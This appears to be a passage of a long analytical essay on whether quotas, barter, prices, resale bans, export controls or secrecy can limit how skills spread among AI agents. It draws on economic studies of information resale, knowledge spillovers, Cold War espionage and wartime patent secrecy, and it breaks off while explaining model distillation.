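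All five agents in a group ran on the same inexpensive model and practised on the same 100 examples, so they had less to teach one another than agents with different jobs would. Timing also mattered. GLM agents that spread four copies across the whole run finished 2.4 points ahead of those that made all four in the first ten rounds, probably because the other agents had produced something worth copying by the later rounds.

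An agent with 12,000 skills is not a thousand times as capable as one with 12. Wei and colleagues point out that a skill library can keep growing while the text a model can take in at once stays limited. *SkillLens* (2026) cites benchmarks in which agents used skills less reliably when they had to choose from large, noisy collections. These limits come from the agent and its computing resources, so they would apply under any exchange rule.

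### Lifetime quotas

A lifetime quota does cap the number of skills an agent can get from others, while a monthly limit lets it keep buying more every month. Suppose that each agent may acquire 100 skills from others in its whole life, and that someone can enforce this. In the thousand-agent example, an agent would then have 112 skills after a year and 220 after ten, because it would still discover one a month on its own but get no more than 100 from others.

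Enforcing the quota requires counting skills, and the count depends heavily on the method. *Agent Skills* (2026) compared names in a skill marketplace and found that nearly half the listings were duplicates. *SkillCenter* (2026) compared the text of files in another collection and classed 11.5% as near-duplicates. In a third collection, with more than 1.4 million files, *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) found that only 0.52% were byte-for-byte duplicates.

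Some of the variation must come from differences between the collections, but each method also has an obvious weakness. Two files with the same name may do different jobs, and under the strictest test, changing one comma makes a file count as new. *Agent Skills* also compared the descriptions by meaning, but found that this didn't reliably separate true duplicates from loosely related skills. An agent close to its limit could put twenty methods into one file and count them as one skill. Model weights have no obvious unit to count.

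The number of skills is also a problem. *SkillsBench* (2026) counted about two million public skills, with 33,692 new ones on a single day in April 2026.

The enforcer also has to know which agent is which. A company with ten agents has ten quotas, and it can start an eleventh agent at any time. If the new agent begins with everything its predecessor had and a fresh allowance of 100, the lifetime quota limits only how fast skills accumulate. Counting inherited skills would fix this, as would counting gifts and private copies, but both require someone to inspect what the agent has, which effectively makes the quota a holding rule.

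### Strict barter

Under strict barter, an agent can receive a skill only by giving one in return at the same moment. This shuts out newcomers that have nothing others want.

Ganesan and Seshadri worked out how much barter slows file sharing. In their model, a file split into k blocks starts on a server and must reach n − 1 other computers, each of which can send one block per round. If the computers share freely, the fastest schedule takes k + log₂ n − 1 rounds when n is a power of two. Under strict barter, only the server gives blocks away, so n − 1 rounds pass before every computer has something to trade. With 1,000 blocks and 1,024 computers, free sharing takes 1,009 rounds, while barter takes at least 1,511.

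Barter works much worse when there is only one skill to spread, because agents without it have nothing to offer and agents with it don't need another copy. The originator has to supply all 1,023 copies itself, as the sole seller does, and has to give them away. If it refuses, the skill never spreads, and the rule does limit newcomers to what they can learn alone.

A single discovery can change a newcomer's position, though. Once it has a skill that no other agent has, it can trade that skill with one agent after another, because it keeps the skill after each swap, whereas it can spend a $10 note only once. If 1,023 other agents each had a different skill, the newcomer could in principle trade its one discovery for all 1,023 skills, provided the other agents didn't get the discovery from each other first.

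Newcomers can also start trading in other ways. In *IPFS* (2014), the design for a file-sharing network, a computer with nothing its partners need looks for pieces they do need and acts as a go-between. Small amounts of credit also help. Ganesan and Seshadri show that if each computer may fall two blocks behind with each partner, barter can be as fast as free sharing, at least when the number of computers is a power of two. But a computer that gets one block on credit from each of 1,023 partners could collect 1,023 blocks and never give anything back.

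Strict barter also rewards computers that send junk in exchange for real data. File-sharing systems can prevent this by checking each block against a cryptographic signature before giving credit for it. A signature on a skill file would show that the file is the one the seller advertised, but not that the skill works.

### Skills that go out of date

So far, agents have never lost a skill. If they do lose skills, the pace of exchange can decide whether a skill survives.

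The standard model comes from the study of diseases that people can catch more than once. Zino and Cao (2021), in *Analysis, Prediction, and Control of Epidemics*, set out the mathematics, which carries over directly. Let x be the share of agents that have a skill. Each holder offers copies at rate β to agents it meets at random, and an offer is useful only if the other agent lacks the skill, which is true of a share 1 − x. Holders lose the skill at rate δ. The share then changes at the rate

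dx/dt = βx(1 − x) − δx.

The share stops changing when gains equal losses, which happens at x = 1 − δ/β if β is greater than δ. If β is equal to δ or smaller, the skill dies out. With a loss rate of 0.1 a month, the results are:

| Copying rate β | Lasting share of agents with the skill |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.08 | 0% |

A tax or waiting period that cut the copying rate from 0.2 to 0.08 would therefore eliminate the skill without banning any sales. This is an exception to the claim that rules on pace affect only speed.

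The exception is weaker if agents can rediscover what they have lost. If 1% of the agents without the skill work it out for themselves each month, about 21% of agents have it in the long run, even at a copying rate of 0.08.

Loss also changes the thousand-agent example. If a tenth of an agent's skills stop working every month, an agent that discovers one a month levels off at 10 skills, because it then loses one for each one it finds. With immediate pooling it levels off at 10,000, and if it can acquire at most ten a month from others, it levels off at 110. So when skills wear out, a limit on the pace of acquisition does cap the number of working skills.

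A limit on the number of skills an agent holds doesn't cap how good they are. An agent that keeps replacing old skills with better ones can become more capable while its total stays at 110. Skills stored in files also don't fade as memories do. A skill for operating one accounting program may stop working when the vendor redesigns it, but the skill then fails for every agent at once, whereas the disease model treats each loss as a separate event. A general method for reconciling accounts could last for decades. An agent that deletes a file can restore it from a backup without dealing with anyone.

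### Harmless skills that are dangerous together

The number of skills is a poor guide to what they can do in combination. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can each be unable to reach a forbidden capability and still reach it together.

For example, one agent can produce invoices in any supplier's house style, which is useful for billing. Another can predict which invoices a company will pay without review, which is useful for auditing. Together they can get a fake invoice paid, though neither can do so alone.

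Write u for the first skill, v for the second and f for the forbidden capability, and let the only rule of combination be that u and v together give f. Spera defines the closure of a set of skills, written cl, as everything an agent can reach from that set by applying such rules. Then

cl({u}) = {u}, cl({v}) = {v}, but cl({u, v}) = {u, v, f}.

The proof consists of two agents that each pass a safety test alone but fail it as a pair. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied combinations of this kind for decades. The result is useful because it rules out the tempting shortcut of certifying each agent separately and assuming that the market as a whole is safe. The patchwork hypothesis raises the same difficulty for general ability.

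Combinations like this seem to be common in ordinary work. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more things at once. The figure is approximate because an automated rule identified many of these steps. It measures how often tools depend on each other and doesn't measure how often the result is dangerous.

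If the two agents only cooperate, they can get the fake invoice paid for as long as they work together, but if they copy each other's skills, each has both u and v and can do it alone from then on. Spera also shows that a group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when their combined skills include some minimal dangerous set, one that would become harmless if any one skill were removed. In a market where skills circulate freely, each agent's skills tend towards the union of all the skills that can reach it. A regulator would therefore learn more by testing that union than by testing each agent as it is today.

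An exchange rule that kept these two agents apart would work as long as no chain of other agents connected them and neither worked out the other's skill independently. But the regulator would have to know in advance that invoice styles and payment predictions were dangerous together. Among 12,000 skills there are about 72 million pairs and 288 billion combinations of three.

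## Prices, licences and bans on resale

A regulator that cannot list the dangerous combinations of skills in advance might try to reduce all trade in skills by making them expensive, since agents would presumably buy fewer. This works only if a skill stays expensive after agents start selling it, which is hard because buyers can't inspect a skill before they pay and can copy it afterwards.

### Paying for something unseen

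Arrow saw a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information, which economists now call the disclosure paradox. Suppose the seller of the reconciliation method asks $500, and the buyer wants to know whether the method is better than its own. The seller could show it the file, but an agent that has read the file has the method and no longer needs to pay. If the seller refuses, the buyer has to guess what the method is worth. Arrow suggested that it might judge by the past value of similar information. Buyers would then overpay for some items and pass over others that would have suited them unusually well.

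A seller of skills can partly avoid this paradox by reconciling a sample of the buyer's accounts and showing only the results. *Reselling information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2024) leaves the paradox to earlier work, but its 2022 draft mentions two remedies. One is a contract under which the seller will sell the idea to the buyer's competitors if the buyer takes it without paying. The other is to release the information gradually and collect payment along the way.

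The paradox can prevent a sale, but the seller can still give the skill away, and does so if it gives in and shows the buyer the file.

### One seller and two buyers

Ali and colleagues focus on resale and assume that everyone knows what the information is worth. Their main example has one seller and two buyers. Here the seller has the reconciliation method, and the buyers are agents that keep the books of a bakery and a garage. The method is worth $1,000 to each buyer (the paper sets the value at 1). Pairs of agents meet at random times and can trade or wait. All three agents prefer money now to money later. When two of them trade, they split evenly the gain from trading now instead of waiting, a rule called symmetric Nash bargaining.

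If the buyers cannot resell, the seller bargains with each of them separately. Waiting delays both sides equally, so they split the value evenly. Each buyer pays $500, and the seller earns $1,000 in total.

Now suppose that buyers can resell, and that the bakery's agent has just bought the method. The garage's agent can get it from either of two sellers. If a seller turns down a deal today, there is roughly an even chance that the other seller will meet the garage's agent first and take the sale. The garage's agent loses only a little time by waiting, because either seller will do. Write p for the price as a share of the method's value, λ for the rate at which each pair meets, r for the rate at which agents discount the future, and γ = λ/(r + 2λ) for the discounted chance that one particular seller gets to the buyer first. An even split of the gains requires

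p(1 − γ) = (1 − p)(1 − 2γ),

which simplifies to p = r/(2r + λ). If agents discount the future at 5% a year and each pair meets once a year, the garage pays about $45. If they meet once a week, it pays 96 cents.

That low price also reduces what the seller can charge for the earlier sale. The second buyer pays almost nothing, so neither the bakery's agent nor the garage's agent wants to buy first. If everyone expects every meeting to end in a sale, the price falls almost to zero for both buyers, and the seller earns almost nothing.

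The seller can do better by refusing to sell to the garage until the bakery has bought. The bakery's agent then gains nothing by waiting for another buyer to go first, so it pays $500. The garage's agent is also content with this, because it and the seller can expect $1,500 between them if they wait. The seller gets $500 from the bakery, and the garage gets a method worth $1,000 almost free. If they traded at once, they would have only $1,000 to share, because the bakery would then pay almost nothing.

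This trick works for a single sale. Ali and colleagues prove that once two agents have the information, its price tends to zero as meetings become more frequent. The proof covers all Markovian equilibria, meaning those in which agents' decisions depend only on who currently has the information.

Letting decisions also depend on past payments solves this problem. In the "prepay equilibrium", the seller asks for money before releasing anything, and accepts it from only one of the two buyers. Suppose the garage pays. The seller then sells the method to the bakery for $500, after which the garage gets it for almost nothing. The garage has paid for the right to go second, which saves it $500. Because there are two buyers and only one can go second, the seller can charge nearly $500 for that right. The seller will release the method afterwards without a contract, because selling it to the bakery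 brings in another $500.

| | One buyer pays | The other pays | Seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot resell | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Resale, with a sale at every meeting | about $0 | about $0 | about $0 |
| Resale, with one buyer made to go first | $500 | about $0 | $500 |
| Resale, with prepayment | $500 in advance | $500 | about $1,000 |

All three agents end up with the method in every row, so the price affects who earns from it but not who gets it. The sums are further apart with 100 buyers, where the seller would earn $50,000 if nobody could resell or if 99 buyers prepaid, but at most $500 in any Markovian equilibrium with resale.

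### What the prices depend on

The collapse in price depends on agents being free to deal with one another. The 2022 draft cites a result by Polanski (2007) that a seller does best in a network where every buyer is connected only to the seller. An exchange rule that licensed one seller for each skill would create that network. The seller could then charge every buyer the full price. The skill would still reach all the buyers, but in the market of 1,024 agents this would take 1,023 rounds instead of 10.

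A minimum price would be hard to maintain for a similar reason. Once two agents have a file that costs almost nothing to copy, either can win a customer by charging the minimum for some other service and including the file for free.

The model also assumes that a skill is equally useful no matter how many others have it. That seems about right for reconciling accounts, but not for a method of spotting mispriced shares, which earns less as more traders use it. Traders who have such a method have a reason not to resell it, so it might stay scarce even without any rule. In the 2020 version of the paper, Ali and colleagues expect their results to hold in such cases, though the effects may be stronger or weaker.

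The prepay equilibrium needs more favourable conditions. Buyers must be able to see how many others have prepaid, which the 2022 draft suggests a public blockchain could show. The set of buyers must be fixed, because an agent that arrives later can get the skill from anyone for almost nothing. There must also be only one seller, because if another agent independently works out the same method, the price collapses before anyone has bought. The disclosure paradox is also worse here, since most buyers have to pay for a file that nobody except the seller has used yet.

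Price can keep some agents from having a skill if the seller charges everyone the same and can enforce a ban on copying. If the price is $500, an agent that values the skill at $300 won't buy it. Arrow observed that property rights in information cause it to be underused to the extent that they are effective. The limit here comes from the enforced ban, because without it the price would soon fall below $300.

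Low resale prices also weaken the reward for developing skills to sell, as Arrow feared, but prepayment restores much of it.

### Making a skill behave like a rival good

Sellers have several ways to make a skill scarce, and each requires somebody to detect something.

A no-resale clause is the simplest rule to write, but it is hard to enforce. The seller has to discover that a file has passed between two machines it does not control, and then prove which customer it came from. The seller could word each customer's copy slightly differently to trace leaks, but an agent can rewrite a page of instructions in seconds, which could remove those differences. A contract also does not normally bind a third party that never signed it.

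Smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement without a court, could in principle fine a buyer for reselling. But Ali and colleagues point out that a buyer can pass the information on outside the system, where the program almost certainly cannot detect the transfer and so cannot impose the fine.

Copyright and patents bind even people who never agreed to a contract. Copyright generally protects the wording of a skill file but not the method, so an agent that writes its own instructions for the same method has probably not infringed. Patents can cover some methods, but to enforce a patent, the owner has to find out that a competitor is using the method inside its own systems, and a court has to decide whether it is the patented one. The patent office also publishes the method, so anyone who reads the patent can learn the skill, though the patent restricts its use.

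Another approach is to sell licence tokens, which are digital permits. Unlike the skill, a token is rival, meaning that only one agent can hold it at a time. If 1,024 agents have copies of a skill that runs only with a token, and there are 100 tokens, 924 agents cannot use the skill at any given moment. Whoever operates the machines has to detect every attempt to run the skill without a token. That is feasible if the seller owns the machines, or if the file is encrypted and only approved software can open it. Detection fails for a plain text file, because an agent that has read the instructions can follow them without a token. To prevent that, someone would have to examine what each agent can do, which would turn the token scheme into a holding rule.

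Selling the service needs the least policing. The bookkeeping agent reconciles the bakery's accounts itself and returns only the result, so the bakery has no file to resell. The seller has to watch its own customers for anyone collecting answers to reconstruct the method, which is a real risk with AI models. Each job also uses the seller's chips, so part of the scarcity is genuine. But the bakery still gets its accounts reconciled without having the skill, just as agent A in the patchwork example got its analysis without learning D's method.

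### China's draft export controls

A current proposal in China makes a similar distinction between a service and the technology behind it. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The ministries would add these to an existing catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts.

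Restricted technology counts as exported if it moves from China to another country, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson quoted by 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report from the state news agency Xinhua. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export, but letting foreign customers use it through a website, an app or a programming interface is not. The draft revision of China's export catalogue also exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers.

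The exemption for public weights would largely spare some models that meet the draft's thresholds. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine analysis, reports that the draft restricts a model's core technology if the model used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0 both have more than 2 trillion weights. The controls would barely affect Kimi K3 because anyone can download it, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed and gets no exemption. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion weights but ranks in the top ten, and it is also exempt because its weights are public.

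The controls would therefore apply mainly to technology that its owners have not yet shared. Even then, an owner seems able to avoid them easily by releasing the technology as open source. The release would qualify for automatic licensing, and once it was public the exemption would presumably apply. The government would at least know about the release, but it could not recall the copies.

AI exports are also harder to detect than exports of other technologies in the same draft. The draft covers methods for making solar panels, and 谢 and 黄 report that these methods usually leave the country with a production line that somebody has to ship, install and adjust. Exporters need a licence to deal with customs, banks and the tax office. A model's weights, however, can cross the border as a file. The authorities might notice a contract, a foreign payment or a new data centre, but a private copy made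 without payment need not leave any of these traces.

The ministries cite the risk that hostile groups will obtain tools such as AI that writes malicious code. They did not design the controls to cap capability, and they say most AI technology will remain free to export. They also plan to remove technologies from the catalogue once these are no longer advanced, according to state broadcaster 央视新闻's account of the spokesperson's answers, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The restriction therefore delays the export of any given technology but does not block it permanently.

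Public comments were due by 15 November 2026. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster and quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). People outside China were already using DeepSeek's models before this, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes.

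### Who owns a worker's method

Licences and resale bans rest on the assumption that somebody owns the skill, but ownership is often unclear when an agent's skill began as an employee's know-how. Qian and Yu (2026) argue in *When workers become ‘skills’* that existing governance may not be enough to settle who owns such skills, who may use them, who shares in the benefits and who is accountable.

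Suppose a bookkeeper has spent ten years learning which mismatches in a ledger matter. While the method is in her head, her employer has to keep paying her to use it. If she writes it into a skill file, the employer can run it on any number of agents after she leaves. She is then in much the same position as the seller in the resale model. The 2020 version of that paper gives the example of a farmer who shares her know-how with another farmer and can no longer get payment or favours for it, because either of them can now pass it on. The bookkeeper's best chance of being paid is before she hands over the file.

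A law could give her a share of what the file later earns, which might well be fairer. To collect it, she would have to know where the file was being used, and her employer's agents could keep using it whether or not she was paid. A right to refuse to write the method down would do more to limit the skill's spread, because if she used that right there would be no file to copy. But an agent could still work out the same method from the company's old ledgers.

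## How knowledge spreads between firms and countries despite restrictions

Employers and governments tried to keep know-how from their rivals long before anyone could store it in a file, and economists have measured some of the results. Human skill should be easier to contain than software, because people learn slowly and one at a time. A restriction that fails with people will therefore probably fail with software too, and even one that works with people may fail with software, depending on why it worked.

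### How soon rivals find out

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published what he described as the first systematic evidence on how quickly technology leaks to rival firms, using data from 100 American companies. Although American law protected patents and trade secrets, rivals generally knew about a company's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and generally had details of how a new product or process worked within about a year.

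A firm that knows how a rival's process works is still some way from using it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures a later stage, when one firm's published work cites another's. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after someone has learned of the earlier work, used it and published the result, so it isn't surprising that these lags are longer than Mansfield's.

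Some of the leakage is deliberate. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains that engineers often need specialised know-how that nobody has published. They can develop it themselves, which is slow and expensive, or ask another specialist. The specialists most likely to know work for competitors making similar products, so engineers at rival firms trade know-how informally, and these trades need not appear in any sales record.

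### Following knowledge through patents

Patents cite earlier patents on related inventions. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, used these citations to test whether knowledge stays near where it originates.

Suppose 10% of the patents citing a Detroit invention also come from Detroit. Local engineers may be learning from one another, or a lot of car research may simply happen there. To separate these explanations, Jaffe and colleagues compared the citing patents with a control group that reflected where related research was already concentrated. If 4% of the controls came from Detroit, concentration would account for four of the ten percentage points, and the other six would need another explanation.

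They found that citing patents were more likely than the control patents to come from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the patents they cited. The effect was particularly clear for metropolitan areas. It faded over time, "but only very slowly". They found no evidence that more basic inventions spread faster than others.

*Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2017) applied the same approach to American patents from 1976 to 2015 and found that the local effect had grown, even though communication had become cheaper. A later version describes following patents granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006 for ten years each. Distance therefore seems to slow the spread of knowledge even when nobody is trying to restrict it, although inventors elsewhere still cite the same patents.

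Patent citations are an imperfect measure of how knowledge spreads. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) notes that patent examiners seem to have supplied most citations until 1992, when the US patent office began requiring applicants to disclose related earlier inventions. Practically every citation Jaffe and colleagues could have counted dates from before then. An examiner's citation shows that two inventions are closely related, but the later inventor may never have heard of the earlier invention. Examiners have no obvious reason to favour patents from the same town, so the local effect is probably real, though neighbours might work on more similar problems than the control group allows for.

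Citations also miss knowledge that people use without patenting anything. A firm that secretly copies a rival's process leaves no citation, and restrictions on sharing probably make such copying more common.

### What the leaks are worth

Research by one firm can help other firms that use similar technology, but it can also take customers from competitors. Studies that combine these effects may badly misjudge how much knowledge is spreading. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) distinguished the two effects by using separate measures of how close firms are in technology and in the products they sell.

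For technology, write T_i for the list of shares of firm i's patents that fall in each patent class. The closeness of firms i and j is

TECH_ij = (T_i · T_j) / (|T_i| |T_j|),

which is 1 if their patents are spread across classes in the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. If one firm has all its patents in signal processing and another has half there and half in optics, their closeness is about 0.71. The same formula, applied to each firm's sales by industry, gives their closeness as competitors. A maker of hearing aids and a maker of sonar might score high on the first measure and zero on the second, so research by one could help the other without costing it any sales.

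Each firm has a pool of outside research to learn from, which is the sum of other firms' accumulated research and development (R&D), weighted by how similar their technology is to its own. A second pool, weighted by how similar their products are, measures the threat from competitors. Firms with promising prospects may all increase their research at once, which could look like learning, so Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives to isolate the effect of the research itself.

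Firms working on similar technologies gained far more from a firm's research than its rivals lost. The return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research.

*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the analysis with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. It estimated the return on additional research at 13.6% for the firm and 57.7% for society. The ratio of society's return to the firm's had risen from about three to about four, so firms had not become better at keeping the benefits to themselves.

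These figures are inferred from a statistical pattern, because nobody observed the knowledge moving. When Lucking and colleagues used tax credits to isolate the effect, the link between neighbours' research and a firm's market value shrank by two-thirds, though the link with its productivity barely changed. The spillovers are probably real, but the exact returns are less certain than such precise figures make them look.

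In the same study, a 10% larger pool of neighbours' research was associated with 12.5% more R&D spending relative to sales among American firms. This does not prove that leaks encourage research, because promising fields may attract many firms at once. But while copying seemed to discourage discovery among the agents that copied one another's skill files, there was no sign that these firms stopped searching because they could learn from others.

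### Spying through an embargo

The American firms in these studies were mostly free to talk, hire and publish, while East Germany faced much stricter restrictions. Soon after the Second World War, Western governments embargoed exports to the communist bloc, at first mainly arms and weapons technology. They later extended the controls to industrial goods with possible military uses through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom).

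East Germany responded by stealing what it could not buy. Its secret police, the Stasi, ran informants in Western companies and universities, and a database of the information they delivered survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the database to estimate how this information affected total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain.

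Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 draft describes the method in most detail. The database lists 189,725 pieces of information, each with keywords such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy". Glitz and Meyersson used the most common keywords to match 151,627 of the pieces to 16 industrial sectors. They then tested whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in sectors that had recently received more information, allowing for each country's patenting and the initial size of the gap.

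The Stasi might have concentrated on sectors that were about to catch up anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson used information from informants who were already in place in 1970, before later priorities could have influenced their recruitment. They also used the loss of informants who stopped reporting. Both checks gave somewhat larger effects than the main estimate. They found no clear effect on the gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries that did not receive the stolen information.

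In the published version, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the total benefit at roughly €10 billion a year. The 2017 draft estimated an effect less than half as large, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

The embargo failed to keep the information out of East Germany. In November 1986 the head of the East German firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Between May and September 1988, informants partly met the request by delivering a sample chip and information on how to make it.

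But East German industry did not catch up. According to the draft, West German productivity was still nearly three times as high in 1989. In computers and electronics, the sector the Stasi targeted most, the West's lead grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989, though it would have reached an estimated 562% without the spying. Nobody can say how much of the remaining gap the embargo caused, because central planning also held East Germany back and there is no East Germany without an embargo to compare it with.

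Stolen information helped most where East German productivity was already close to the West's. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the initial productivity gap, and the estimated effect was about six times as large in the group with the smallest gap as in the third group. In the group with the largest gap, they could not distinguish it from zero. A factory that could nearly make a chip already had engineers who understood the stolen plans. Economists call this ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity.

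Most of the benefit from Stasi espionage came from a small number of items. Evaluators rated only 2.8% of the items they assessed as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. An embargo that blocked nine leaks out of ten could therefore still fail if one of these items got through.

East German sectors that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents of their own, the opposite of the American pattern. The historian Kristie Macrakis considered the whole spying effort a failure, partly because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson agree that spying crowded out domestic research but think the gains were much larger than the losses.

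### Patents under seal

Wartime secrecy in the United States was more successful, at least for a while. From July 1940 the patent office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret and could withhold the patent for as long as necessary. From 1941, anyone who broke an order risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Gross estimates that the office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications. In the most sensitive fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, orders covered more than half of applications at the height of the war. The government lifted most of the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

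To test whether the secrecy worked, Gross looked for words that first appeared in patent titles during the war, such as "radar", from an application filed in March 1942. He then tracked how often those words appeared in other patents and in books scanned by Google. Words from secret patents were no more common than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped. Gross also searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont. Almost no terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 they were about as common as terms from other patents.

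The orders also delayed inventions that would have built on the secret ones. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, which had been secret for much longer. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was lost but the original ideas were not permanently forgotten.

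Firms suffered longer-lasting harm. Those that received many orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without wartime research contracts. Some may have stopped inventing, while others may have kept inventing without applying for patents.

A permanent secrecy law has applied since 1951, but the patent office rarely uses it, issuing 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) matched patents that had been under secrecy orders with similar ones that had not, and found that the secret ones had far fewer follow-on inventions.

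The wartime orders had an unusual advantage because inventors brought their secrets to the government themselves. Examiners knew who had each invention, and applicants had a lot to lose by talking. An inventor who never applied for a patent could not receive an order.

Gross's tests also detect only open publication. If a foreign agent had photographed a secret application, no new words would have appeared in American books. The U.S. government kept the patents from its atomic project secret after the war, yet the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, with help from spies.

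Under the secrecy orders, applicants could still use their inventions internally and offer them to the government, and research contractors could ask permission to share them with military suppliers. The orders kept the knowledge from the public, but they did not cap the highest level of capability because the war effort still used it.

### Know-how that stays with people

An employer can also restrict the person who has the knowledge. A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a competitor for a set time after leaving. Most such agreements are unenforceable in California, so an engineer in Silicon Valley can usually leave one chip designer and start at another immediately. Where courts enforce them, the employee has to wait, move away or change fields, and may lose income and practice.

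A non-compete can delay a rival that needs one particular person, but when it expires, the employee brings the rival whatever knowledge is still useful. Meanwhile, the rival can study the finished product or hire someone who learned the same methods elsewhere, and its engineers can keep talking to their counterparts.

These agreements matter because much human know-how is hard to move in any other way. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can use but cannot fully put into words, such as a welder's sense of when the metal is about to run. A newcomer has to learn it by practising, usually alongside someone who already has it. American industrial spies in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries looked for skilled workers as well as machines, because somebody had to run and maintain the machines. Tacit knowledge probably also explains part of the local effect in patent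 citations, since people who live near each other can watch each other work. It probably explains part of East Germany's trouble with technologies it was far from mastering, too.

Two cryptographic inventions from the Second World War remained under secrecy orders until the patent office granted the patents in 2000. An official secret can therefore last more than half a century, though others may have had the same ideas in the meantime.

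China's centuries-long monopoly on silk ended in the sixth century, when two monks smuggled silkworm eggs to the Byzantine Empire, probably inside bamboo canes. Silk workshops soon appeared around the eastern Mediterranean. Knowing the process had not been enough for outsiders to make silk, because they also needed silkworms. But silkworms breed, so one successful theft could supply a whole industry.

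### Which of these brakes apply to software

Non-compete agreements work because a person can hold only so many jobs and cannot easily hide where they work. An agent's skills can be copied to a competitor while the agent stays at its old job, so the original owner may not notice the copying. The threat of prison still deters the people who run the agents, if someone can trace the copy back to them.

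Tacit knowledge protects software from copying much less than it protects a human craft. A model also has know-how that nobody can put into words, but it is stored in the weights, so anyone who copies them gets it without having to explain or practise it. A written skill file is more like a craftsman's manual, because it contains only what somebody managed to write down.

Distance should also matter less, to the extent that it limits the spread of knowledge by making it harder for people to meet. It could still have an indirect effect if companies share their agents' skills mainly with partners they know personally.

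Absorptive capacity does apply to software. An agent may be unable to follow a stolen skill file, just as chip plans were of little use without a factory that could make the chip. Physical equipment was also harder to smuggle in quantity than documents, and the same is true of the computing hardware that agents run on. But a better model can make an old skill file usable overnight, whereas training a new generation of engineers takes years.

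Secrecy can also work for software. A model's weights may be easier to guard than a process known to a whole factory of people, because a company can keep the weights on its own machines and limit who has access. But a single leak could release everything at once, including know-how that no employee could have carried away in their head. While the secret holds, outsiders can't copy the skill, but the owner's own agents can still use it and improve on it.

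## Copying skills from a model's answers

A company can keep its model's weights secret and still sell the model's work, as when the bookkeeping agent reconciles the bakery's accounts itself. The skill seems to stay with the seller. If it did, the premise that useful dealings pass skills on would fail for every market in services.

But the bakery also has a record of which accounts went in and which answers came out, and a developer can train another model on such records. This kind of training is called distillation. The model that learns is the student, and the model that supplied the answers is the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They can also distil somebody else's model if they can buy enough of its answers.

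### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it gives every candidate a score z, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_a = exp(z_a/τ) / Σ_b exp(z_b/τ).

Here p_a is the probability of candidate a, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over all candidates. At τ = 1, the p_a are the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature makes them more even.

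In the fullest form of distillation, the student sees all the teacher's probabilities and learns to reproduce them. The loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible, is given by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, as

L = −τ² Σ_a p_a log q_a,

where p is the teacher's probability for each candidate, q is the student's, and both use the same temperature.

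Suppose the bookkeeping agent has to sort a mismatch between the ledger and the bank statement into one of three categories, each represented by a single token.

| | Will clear by itself | Needs a correcting entry | Needs investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, τ = 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Teacher, τ = 2 | 70% | 22% | 7% |
| Student before training, τ = 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

At τ = 1, the student's loss starts at 0.76 and reaches its minimum of 0.36 if the student matches the teacher exactly. The minimum is above zero because the teacher gives some probability to more than one answer.

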